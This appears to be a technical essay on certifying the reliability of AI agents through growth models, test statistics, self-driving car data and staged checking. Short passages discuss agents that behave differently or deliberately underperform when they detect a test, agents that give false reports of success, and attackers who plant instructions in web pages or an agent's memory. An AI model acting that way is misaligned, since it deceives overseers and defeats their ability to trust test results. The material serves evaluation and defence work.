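A hundred copies of an agent could run for a combined 25,000 hours in about ten days, which would take a single copy almost three years. Running many copies is easy compared with noticing each failure, finding its cause and repairing it before testing continues.

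### Why rare faults make such a difference

In the Goel–Oku­moto example, each of the 100 faults causes a failure once per 100 hours on average. After 660 hours of testing and repair, the expected number of faults left is 0.13. The model reaches 99% reliability by predicting that almost no faults remain.

If the program also had 13 faults that each caused a failure only once in 10,000 hours, they would produce about a quarter of a failure in total during the first 200 hours, so the test record would look the same. At 660 hours, each fault would still have a 94% chance of remaining, and together they would cause about another 1% of 8-hour runs to fail, doubling the program's failure rate.

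Real programs contain many faults that very rarely cause failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces figures that Adams published in 1984 on nine IBM software products. Adams sorted the faults by how long each would take, on average, to cause a failure. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, with a mean time to failure of 5,000 years.

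For the first product, Adams's figures imply that the two most common classes held 1.9% of the faults but caused 66% of the failures, while the two rarest classes held 63% of the faults and caused 2.4% of the failures. Repairing a few common faults therefore helps a great deal, but later repairs bring little visible improvement. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny, though it is one of the few public data sets that record how much people used the software.

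Adams's figures can also show how far each growth curve would mislead a tester. A program with 100 faults in the same proportions as the first product's, with time scaled so that it starts at 1 failure per hour, would have about 26 failures in the first 200 hours. A Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to that record estimates about 31 faults in total and predicts 99% success on 8-hour runs after 560 hours of testing. The true success rate would then be about 77%. A Musa–Okumoto curve fitted to the same record predicts that reaching 99% will take 10,800 hours, when it would actually take about 9,000.

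Lyu reports the same weakness in the exponential models, which sometimes estimate a total number of failures almost equal to the number already seen. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives a worked example in which a program had failed 98 times in testing, and an exponential model estimated an eventual total of 105 failures, with an upper limit of 115. Those figures may have been right for that program, but a test record provides little evidence about faults too rare to have appeared in it. A range this narrow therefore comes mostly from the assumption that all faults are equally likely to cause a failure.

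Rare faults matter more when many people use the same software. In a program with 100 faults like those in Adams's first product, the two rarest classes of fault would together cause a failure about once every 40 years at one installation, but about twice a month across a thousand installations. Thousands of customers may run agents built on the same language model, so a fault that no single customer would expect to encounter could still harm somebody every week.

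### A worst-case bound

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield avoid choosing a curve. They still assume that programmers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure and that repairs don't affect the other faults. But they let each fault have its own failure rate, and their method doesn't require knowing those rates.

Take one fault that causes failures at rate *λ*. The chance that it has caused none by time *t*, and so is still in the program, is e^(−*λt*). Its expected contribution to the failure intensity is therefore *λ* e^(−*λt*). This is small if *λ* is high, because testers have probably found the fault already, and small if *λ* is low, because the fault rarely does anything. Setting the derivative with respect to *λ* to zero gives

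e^(−*λt*)(1 − *λt*) = 0

so the worst rate is *λ* = 1/*t*. Substituting it back gives a contribution of 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. No fault can do worse than that, so *N* faults leave an expected intensity of at most

*N* / (e*t*)

For 100 faults, the bound is 36.8/*t* failures per hour after *t* hours of testing, or 0.18 after 200 hours and 0.0037 after 10,000. The Goel–Okumoto example equals the bound at 100 hours, when all its faults have the worst possible rate, and falls far below it afterwards. To guarantee 99% success on an 8-hour run, 8 × 36.8/*t* must be no more than 0.01005, which requires about 29,000 hours of testing.

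This bound is pessimistic, because the failure rate that gives the worst case changes as testing continues, and no real set of faults can match it throughout. The program built from Adams's figures needed only about 9,000 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about 4.2 times too high. They later obtain a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming a typical spread of rates.

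The bound also gives a minimum for the number of faults a program started with. Littlewood reports test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures in 6,380 seconds of testing, its estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures in 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold. By the end, the testing time was 70 times the mean time to failure. The bound allows a ratio of at most *N*/e, so the program must have started with at least 190 faults, and at least 60 remained.

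Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several real systems. In a set of experimental programs with 31 known faults, nearly all the times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. The one that was far shorter came from a fault that a repair had introduced. A telephone switching system did more than ten times better than the bound at some stages but fell below it when engineers installed switches at new sites, probably because new customers used the software differently. For this system and two others, they guessed that the number of faults, *N*, was 1.5 times the number already found. A real forecast would be harder because it requires estimating *N* before the failures happen.

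### Whether an agent has faults to count

An ordinary program that fails on a particular input will usually fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, whereas an agent may fail a task one day and complete it the next with nothing changed. Growth models can still apply to agents, because they require only that a source of failures has a steady rate and that a repair can remove the source. An agent's tools, permissions and file paths contain many ordinary faults of this kind.

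Faults are harder to count in the language model itself. A tendency to misread ambiguous instructions could count as one fault or ten thousand, depending on how finely someone divides the instructions, and *N* has no meaning until they decide. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, in which testing and repair never lower the failure rate. An agent that mostly made one-off misjudgments would be close to that case.

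People may disagree about whether a run has failed. *Agents as Software* (2026) calls the way people program agents "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified", and proposes starting with proper specifications. Without a specification, two reviewers could count different numbers of failures for the same agent and so fit different reliability growth curves.

Growth models also assume that testers notice every failure. In Advani's data, 36% of failures overall were hidden by false reports of success. If the same share of every fault's failures went unnoticed, testers would take longer to find each fault, and the 29,000 hours in the bound would become about 46,000. Testers would never find a fault that always produced a convincing false report, so no amount of testing would lower its contribution to the failure rate.

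### Repairs that don't hold

A programmer who corrects a wrong file path has probably removed that fault for good. Someone who adds "always check the account number" to an agent's prompt has only made one kind of error less likely, and may have changed how the agent handles other tasks. Similarly, an agent retrained on failed examples may learn those examples and still fail on slightly different ones.

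In the Goel–Okumoto example, if half of all repairs introduced a new fault of the same size as the old one, the testing needed for 99% success would double to about 1,330 hours, and if every repair did, the agent would never improve.

Diagnosis is also slower for agents, since a developer may need to see many similar failures to work out what they have in common. Bishop and Bloomfield find that if each fault has to cause *d* failures before anyone removes it, the bound is *d* times higher. With ten failures per repair, the guarantee for the 8-hour run would take about 290,000 hours instead of 29,000.

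Littlewood's main objection is that a repair could introduce a fault far worse than the one it removed, and earlier failures give no evidence about the new fault. As a precaution, he recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair. Few developers of ordinary software need to be so strict, because a small correction to one function rarely affects the rest of the program. The case for strictness is stronger with agents, because even a single sentence in a prompt is part of the input to every decision.

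### What a new model version does to the evidence

Growth models describe one program that changes a little at a time, but many agents run on a language model that another company trains and replaces, sometimes several times a year. A new version may be better on average and still fail on tasks that the old one handled well.

Bishop and Bloomfield argue that changes to software matter little in the long run. A fault introduced at time *c* contributes at most 1/(e(*t* − *c*)) to the failure rate at time *t*, and once *t* is much larger than *c* this is nearly the same as for an original fault. But an agent may never run long enough for this to apply. Suppose an agent with 100 possible faults has had 30,000 hours of testing and repair, enough for the bound to guarantee 99% success on an 8-hour run. A new model version then replaces ten of the faults with ten new ones. After another 100 hours,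 the bound guarantees only 74%, and getting back to 99% takes about 9,000 hours. If the update replaced all 100 faults, getting back to 99% would take about 29,000 hours.

How much of an agent's test record still applies after a repair depends on what changed. After a correction to one tool, the record for tasks that never use it should remain valid. Changing the prompt puts more of the record in doubt, though a developer could rerun old tasks to see which results have changed. Retraining can change the agent's behaviour on any task, and a new model version certainly can, so the old record is then a reason to expect a certain reliability but no longer a measurement of it. Pan and colleagues, who treat retraining and policy changes as repairs, similarly want developers to record each change and retest whatever it affects, because evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents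 it draws on change.

Growth models already work less well for services that change constantly. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, studied seven years of outages in machine learning services with billions of users and found that one-parameter curves fitted the outage counts poorly. Yim attributes this partly to developers releasing updates every day or week, which keeps adding faults as well as removing them, so there is no fixed total number of faults for a curve to approach. The monthly outage counts rose in some periods, fell in others and dropped substantially after about 40 months. General forecasting methods did better, with errors under 6% when predicting a year of outages that had one particular cause. These methods extend patterns in past counts, so they would be no more useful than a growth model for judging a new update.

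### When people change what they delegate

A growth model's prediction applies only if the program keeps doing the same mix of work as it did in testing. Musa and Ackerman call this mix the operational profile, and they tell testers to choose test cases in proportion to how often each kind comes up in use. An agent tested mainly on short bug fixes could have an excellent record and still be unreliable at moving a database.

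According to Bishop and Bloomfield, a program's failure rate jumps when it moves into a new kind of work, because the faults that only this work can trigger have had effectively no testing time. Once the program has been through all its kinds of work several times, the jumps average out. The telephone switches showed these jumps as they reached new sites.

People who delegate to agents rarely keep the mix of tasks constant. OpenAI's researchers, for example, moved on to longer and more high-level tasks during the year, and each such move gives an agent tasks on which it has had little testing.

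A delegator can reduce the problem by keeping a separate record for each kind of task. Each record then contains fewer failures, though, and growth models need many. Musa and Ackerman had 98 in their example, and an agent with ten separate records might take a long time to produce that many in each.

### Self-driving cars

The best tests of growth models on AI so far have come from self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars on California's public roads must report every disengagement, when the car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over. They also report the miles driven, so researchers can calculate disengagements per mile.

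*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied eight growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. After each disengagement, every model predicted the distance to the next one from the record so far. The researchers then checked how well each model's probabilities matched what happened. When a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within a certain distance, that should happen about 30% of the time.

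Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Goel–Okumoto was among the optimistic ones, and Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated. Many rare faults in Waymo's cars could explain this pattern, but so could changes in the roads and the drivers. When the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, most of the predictions moved closer together, at a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement, but Goel–Okumoto remained too optimistic. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers had to place the disengagements at random points within each month.

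The exact dates became available in December 2017. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used them to model individual vehicles from four companies over the next two years and found reliability growth at some of the companies. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same period using monthly totals for each company. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

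| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo, which had the lowest rate, showed no measurable improvement. This may be because repairs achieve less once the common faults are gone, or because Waymo moved its cars to harder routes. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson process would. Ignoring this would have made Waymo's slight decline look more convincing than it was.

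A disengagement is also an imperfect measure of failure. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes the public repository holding these data, treats the disengagement rate as representative of the reliability of the cars' AI. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against using it to measure safety, because drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to and sometimes fail to when they should. Zhao and colleagues add that as the cars improve, drivers may trust them more and become worse at stepping in. The number of disengagements could then fall because drivers miss more failures, which would make the cars more dangerous. Records of how often people correct their agents have the same weakness, since someone who has stopped reading the agent's work will also stop correcting it.

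Zhao and colleagues consider growth models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for showing that a car meets a very strict safety target. A model may have predicted hundreds of past failures well, but its users can't be confident in the one prediction they need, for the car after its latest update. If that update made the car much worse, the model wouldn't reflect this until the next failure.

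### Language-model agents

No one appears to have published a growth model fitted to the failures of a language-model agent. The nearest example that Pan and colleagues give is an experiment by Faddi and colleagues (2025) on an image classifier. They corrupted its input images in ways designed to cause mistakes, retrained it repeatedly and counted its errors. Growth models that included details such as the strength of the corruption tracked the errors better. The classifier's accuracy sometimes fell during retraining before it recovered, which the basic Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models don't allow. A classifier takes no actions, so the experiment didn't cover tools, permissions or long tasks.

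Pan and colleagues think the same statistical methods would work for agents if the data existed. Public incident reports omit the number of attempts, and most benchmark studies use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers planted. A usable record would list each failure with the hours or tool calls since the last one, the model and prompt versions, the tools and permissions, and what the developers changed afterwards.

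With such a record, a company could check whether its agent's failures follow Goel–Okumoto, Musa–Okumoto or neither by using each model to predict the next failure, as Zhao and colleagues did. Until someone does this, a developer has more reason to use Musa–Okumoto to plan how long to test an agent. It did better on Waymo's cars and on a program built from Adams's figures, and if it is wrong, the developer will probably just have done some unnecessary testing. A developer who wrongly relied on Goel–Okumoto could release an agent that fails on nearly a quarter of its 8-hour runs while expecting it to fail on 1%.

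## Test statistics: how many trials it takes to certify high reliability

A growth model can help a developer plan how long to keep testing and repairing an agent, but the released version still needs its own test. In the simplest test, the tester draws tasks at random from the work the agent will do, makes no repairs during the test, and passes the agent only if it never fails.

### The zero-failure test

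If an agent completes each task with probability *R* and its runs are independent, it completes *n* tasks in a row with probability *R* to the power *n*. A 99% reliable agent completes 100 tasks in a row 37% of the time, so 100 straight successes are weak evidence that an agent is more than 99% reliable. A 99% reliable agent completes 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees an agent complete 299 tasks without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least 99% reliable.

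For any target *R* and confidence level *C*, the tester needs *R*^*n* to be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*

| Success rate to certify | Clean trials, 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to control policies learned by trial and error, and finds that about 45 runs without a failure certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

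When the failure rate *p* is small, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is close to e^(−*np*), which drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to eight public test suites for AI models, most of which measure how often a model produces harmful output. A clean result on a suite of 520 prompts puts the upper limit at 0.57%. A clean result on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, could lower the limit to 0.14%, still above the 0.1% failure rate that three nines requires.

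The 95% describes how hard the test is to pass, not the probability that an agent that passed is good enough. Suppose a company tests 100 agents that are 98.9% reliable and one that is 99.9% reliable. About four of the 100 will complete all 299 tasks by luck, and the better agent has a 74% chance of doing so. Most of the agents that pass would therefore be slightly below the 99% standard.

### What one failure costs

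An agent that fails once can still qualify, but only in a longer test. Certifying 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 trials if no failures are allowed. Allowing one failure raises that to 473, because the chance that a 99% reliable agent fails at most once must be below 5%. Allowing two failures takes 628 trials, and allowing three takes 773.

The longer tests reject good agents less often. An agent must be far better than 99% reliable to be likely to complete 299 tasks without a failure. At 99.5%, it passes 22% of the time, and to have a 90% chance of passing it must fail no more than about once in 2,800 tasks. A 99.9% reliable agent passes this test 74% of the time, but it passes 99% of the time when the test has 773 trials and allows three failures.

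The tester has to choose the rule for passing before the test starts. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 has given the agent two chances to pass. An agent that is exactly 99% reliable would pass 7.6% of the time under this procedure, so the confidence is about 92%, not 95%. *CORE-RL* recommends enlarging a test only while the early results show that certification is still achievable. This saves trials on agents that are unlikely to pass, but the confidence calculation has to account for every point at which the tester could have stopped.

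Measuring an agent's failure rate, or comparing two agents, takes more trials than certifying that an agent meets a standard. A tester must observe about 96 failures to estimate a failure rate to within 20%, according to a formula that Kalra and Paddock use for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, so an agent that fails 1% of the time would need about 9,600 trials. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,700 trials of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. A company could therefore show that two agents both meet a 99% standard with far fewer trials than it would need to find out which is better.

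### Certifying long tasks

For 299 trials on eight-hour tasks, timing a person once on each task would take 2,392 hours, almost as much human work as METR collected for its entire 2025 suite. Certifying 99.9% reliability would take 23,960 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person, and more if some attempts failed.

Running the agent takes much less time. At five times human speed, it would need 478 hours for the 299 tasks, and a hundred copies could finish in about five hours. An organisation that only wants to know whether the agent can do a particular job, such as closing the monthly accounts, can also skip the timing and use old cases that its staff have already completed. But monthly accounts provide only 12 cases a year, so the company would need 25 years of records to find 299.

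Shorter tasks don't solve the problem. If the hazard were constant, only the total length of work completed without failure would matter, so about 2,400 one-hour tasks would certify the same hourly failure rate as 299 eight-hour ones. The human hours would be the same, and the result would depend on the hazard staying constant up to the eighth hour, which one-hour tasks can't test.

### Running the same task again

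Repeating tasks looks like a cheap way to get more trials. Six runs on each of METR's 228 tasks give 1,368 runs, which would certify nearly 99.8% if they were all independent and successful. They aren't independent, because an agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again. If the correlation between runs of the same task is *ρ* and there are *m* runs per task, the usual correction divides the number of runs by

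1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With six runs per task and an assumed correlation of 0.7, this comes to 4.5, so the 1,368 runs provide about as much information as 304 independent trials. Running every task a hundred times would raise that number only to 324. A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for at least one agent, since the accuracy and consistency of the most accurate agent in Princeton's GAIA results imply almost exactly that value.

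Kaur points out that this correction is only approximate for records with no failures and recommends modelling the correlation directly. In a beta-binomial model, where each task has its own failure rate, 228 tasks with six clean runs each provide as much evidence against a 1% average failure rate as about 400 independent trials. That is more than 304 but less than a third of the nominal 1,368.

Different tasks can be correlated too. If a test suite contains families of 25 similar tasks and the correlation within each family is only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of tasks. Ten bugs planted in the same program may test much the same skill, so it is usually better to spend money on new kinds of task than on more runs or close variants.

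Published results don't always make clear what counted as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response (95% range 0.33% to 3.09%), but not how often a user would receive one.

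### Limits at very high reliability

Before AI agents, engineers had found that testing alone can't certify systems with the most demanding reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers. Repairing faults during testing didn't help enough. For one experimental program, they estimated that finding the last fault that needed fixing would take 340,000 years.

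Such strict requirements have a practical basis, because small risks add up across many aircraft and years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of getting through another *t* hours after *t*₀ clean hours is

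*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 99% chance of completing the next eight-hour task, the observer would need 792 hours without a failure, which is 99 tasks. That is about a third of the 299 required earlier, because the formula averages over all the failure rates the agent might have instead of ruling out the high ones. The formula suits someone about to delegate a single task, but a company planning to delegate thousands has more reason to insist on 299, because it would suffer repeated failures if the agent's failure rate turned out to be high.

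Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries were much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars were no worse on injuries.

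Waymo has since driven distances of this order. EV Wire (2026) reported that the company's March 2026 safety data covered more than 220 million miles without a human driver, and that its cars were adding over 4 million a week. At that pace, they would have passed 275 million about 14 weeks later. But the cars covered this distance in service, while the software and routes were changing, so it was not a test of one fixed system before release. The prediction for common events also looks about right. Waymo (2026) reported that after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had been in 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a statistically significant difference.

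An agent's overseer can learn about frequent, minor failures fairly quickly, but using them to estimate how often rare, severe failures occur requires assuming a ratio between the two. If one failure in a hundred is severe, a 1% failure rate implies one severe failure in 10,000 tasks. Confirming that one failure in a hundred is severe requires observing many failures.

### Starting with some confidence

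The zero-failure test does not use what the tester knew beforehand. Bayesian methods include it by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating it as results come in. But after a test with no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which may be little more than guesses.

The conservative Bayesian inference described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* requires the assessor to make only one limited claim, such as being 80% confident that the agent fails no more than once in 1,000 tasks. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that claim, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

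Call the confidence *θ*, the failure rate in the claim *ε*, and the highest acceptable failure rate *p*. After *n* clean trials, the worst case puts probability *θ* on a failure rate of exactly *ε* and the rest on a rate barely above *p*, where failures are hardest to detect. The final confidence that the agent is acceptable is then

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

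Setting *ε* to 0.1% and *p* to 1% gives these requirements for reaching 95%:

| Starting confidence that the agent is at least 99.9% reliable | Clean trials needed to be 95% confident of 99% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the agent is good enough needs more trials than the ordinary test requires, but the result is stronger because it gives the probability that the agent is good enough. The method saves trials only for an assessor who was already fairly confident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about cars, for which high starting confidence could make the required mileage feasible.

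Under this method, a single failure raises the number of trials needed from 173 to 845, if the assessor also accepts that no agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. The increase is large because, with one failure, the least favourable starting point places the 80% on an almost perfect agent, which would hardly ever have failed.

It isn't obvious what evidence would justify the 80%. The paper on operational testing suggests looking at how often similar systems, developed and checked in the same way, were as good as claimed. Few agents have such a history, because establishing that even one predecessor was 99.9% reliable would have taken about 3,000 trials without a failure. The paper's other suggestion, a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, is more promising. For example, a permission check that blocks every deletion is short enough to analyse completely.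 The check could justify high confidence that the agent won't delete the database, but not that it will do the job correctly.

The formula above also assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to assessors who doubt this. They find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence eventually becomes less confident as a perfect record grows longer. In some cases, a perfect record gives less confidence than one with a few failures. This makes sense if failures might come in clusters, because isolated failures show that they don't, while a perfect record could mean only that the test never reached a cluster.

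Confidence can also grow during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company first deploys a system on a small scale and expands as it continues to run without failures. With an agent, a company might begin with ten tasks a week that staff can undo, and expand after a few months. The early users bear more of the risk, so the scheme is acceptable only if the first failures are tolerable.

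### Accelerated testing

Manufacturers often run a product harder than any customer would, to produce years of wear in weeks. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this with AI: running more tasks in a given time, feeding in deliberately difficult or corrupted inputs, and degrading the AI's environment, for instance by breaking its tools.

Running more tasks in less time is the safest of the three because it doesn't change the tasks, but how much it helps depends on how often the real system handles an input. In Butler and Finelli's example, where each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight computer that handles ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing. A system with the same reliability target that handles one input a month needs 16 days, because it makes so few decisions in its working life. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process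 each input, and that someone has to decide whether every answer was right. The method suits an agent that prepares one report a week, since 299 reports represent nearly six years of use, provided the testers can find 299 realistic requests and mark the results.

Testing on difficult inputs makes failures more common, but testers must then convert the failure rate in the test into one for normal use. They can do this if they know how often the difficulty occurs. Suppose a tool times out in 5% of an agent's tasks. If testers force a timeout in 299 tasks and the agent handles them all, it fails in less than 1% of timeouts, which add less than 0.05% to its overall failure rate. If timeouts were the only cause of failure, this would certify 99.95% reliability with a twentieth of the 5,990 trials that random testing needs. Agents usually fail for other reasons too, so the other 95% of tasks still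 need their own test. If testers don't know how often a difficulty occurs, they can still use it to find faults, but not to calculate the failure rate in normal use.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All these numbers hold only if the tester can tell success from failure. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct work, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 tasks. Over the 2,995 trials needed to certify 99.9% reliability, the same grader would wrongly fail a perfect agent about 30 times.

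Testers can fix grading errors by rechecking each recorded failure, since there are few of them. But rechecking failures alone can only raise the agent's score, because any error they find will be one that counted against it. A fair review would also cover a random sample of the successes.

Missed failures are harder to deal with. If a grader misses a fraction *s* of failures, a clean test limits only the rate of failures the grader can detect, and the limit on the true rate becomes about 3 / [*n*(1 − *s*)]. In Advani's data, 36% of failures were reported as successes. If a grader accepted the agent's reports and missed that share of failures, certifying 99% reliability would take 467 clean trials instead of 299.

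This correction works only if the grader misses failures at random, not if it always misses one kind, such as a plausible number copied from the wrong year's accounts. A tester can look for such blind spots by planting known errors in finished work and counting how many the grader catches. Showing that it catches at least 99% of them takes another 299 planted errors, all caught.

### Unrepresentative tasks and new versions

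Like a growth model's prediction, a test result holds only for the mix of tasks that the testers used. Suppose an agent always fails on scanned documents, which make up 5% of a company's work but never appear in the test. After 299 clean trials, the tester can still claim 99% reliability on the other 95% of the work, but only about 94% on the company's work as a whole. Kaur notes more generally that a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption linking the test to real use.

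Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from users of AI chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This difference is partly deliberate, because the benchmarks' creators wanted to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. A low failure rate on these prompts therefore doesn't establish a low failure rate in everyday use.

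A new model version creates a similar gap between the agent that was tested and the one in use. If there is a 10% chance that an update made the agent much worse, no number of results from the old version can raise confidence in the new one above 90%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that carry evidence across a change, but they rely on reasons to believe that the new version is no worse. A company that has only the provider's assurance needs to retest. If the provider updates the model every two months and each test takes one month, the company will have a current certificate only half the time.

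### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. It might follow its rules more carefully than usual, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability. Either would make test results an unreliable guide to real use, even if the test tasks perfectly matched the real ones.

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never breaks a rule in those. Only about 30 of 299 clean trials would then show how it behaves when it believes the work is real, and 30 clean trials can only show that its failure rate is below about 10%. Certifying 99% reliability would take nearly 3,000 clean trials. If the agent recognised every test, even a million clean trials would put no upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

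Kaur adds that the trials may not be independent in this situation. If the model classifies the setting as a test once and then follows one policy throughout, the trials reveal little more than that policy, and more tasks in the same artificial setting would add almost nothing. It would be better to vary the setting or to grade a random sample of real work, which has no signs of a test for the agent to detect.

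Grading real work also checks earlier tests. If an agent passed a test for 99% reliability but failed 5 of its first 100 real tasks, chance would be a poor explanation, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail 5 or more of 100 tasks less than once in 250 times. The overseer would know not to rely on the certificate, but still couldn't tell whether the agent had recognised the test or the test had used the wrong tasks.

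### When an attacker chooses the input

Random testing measures how an agent does on average over the inputs it is likely to meet, but an attacker looks for the input where it does worst. Suppose an agent hands over a password in response to one request in a million. It has a 97% chance of handling 29,956 random requests without a failure, which would certify 99.99% reliability, yet an attacker who knows the right request can get the password every time.

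An attacker can keep trying until an attempt works. By the same calculation testers use, if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding within 299 attempts. An agent that resists 99% of attacks therefore has little protection if anyone can email it as often as they like. Pan and colleagues describe how attackers without direct access to an agent can hide instructions in a web page it will read or plant false information in its memory, where it can influence later tasks.

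Skilled human attackers provide better evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team would break into a weak agent 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the agent is weak drop to a ninth of their previous value. Kaur calculates that a list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to provide as much evidence, if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of exposing a weak agent and half that chance of exposing a strong one. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sent a hundred messages, because each message built on earlier replies.

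The result also depends on how often the team breaks into strong agents. If it breaks into 90% of weak agents and 85% of strong ones, a failed campaign reduces the odds of weakness by only a third. Few testers know both rates. A team can estimate the first by attacking an agent with a known weakness, but estimating the second requires an agent known to be secure, which is much harder to find. Even then, the estimates apply only to the methods the team used, not to new ones an attacker might invent.

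## Checking, retrying and voting: how far a system can be more reliable than its agent

An organisation may get reliable work from an agent that isn't reliable enough to do a long task on its own. It can check the work in stages, retry failed attempts, or have several agents vote on each answer. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can recognise a failure and whether failures are independent.

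### Checking each stage

Suppose a task has eight stages, an agent gets each one right 92% of the time, and one bad stage spoils the result. The agent then does the whole task correctly with probability 0.92^8, or about 51%.

The next case adds a checker who catches 90% of bad stages, never rejects a good one, and sends each rejected stage back until a version passes. Of every 1,000 attempts at a stage, 920 are good and pass, 72 are bad and go back, and 8 are bad but pass. A stage that passes is therefore right 920 times in 928, or 99.1% of the time, and all eight stages are right 93% of the time. The agent does only about 8% more work than without the checker.

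In general, if *p* is the success rate per stage, *c* the share of bad stages that the checker catches and *n* the number of stages, the chance of a correct result is

[*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))]^*n*

| Bad stages caught | A passed stage is right | All eight stages are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 51% |
| 50% | 95.8% | 71% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

A checker who catches half the errors still helps a lot, but the task fails 29% of the time instead of 7%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, the checker could miss only about one bad stage in 70.

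False alarms matter much less. If the checker also rejected 10% of good stages, the result would still be right 93% of the time, and the agent's extra work would rise from 8% to 20%.

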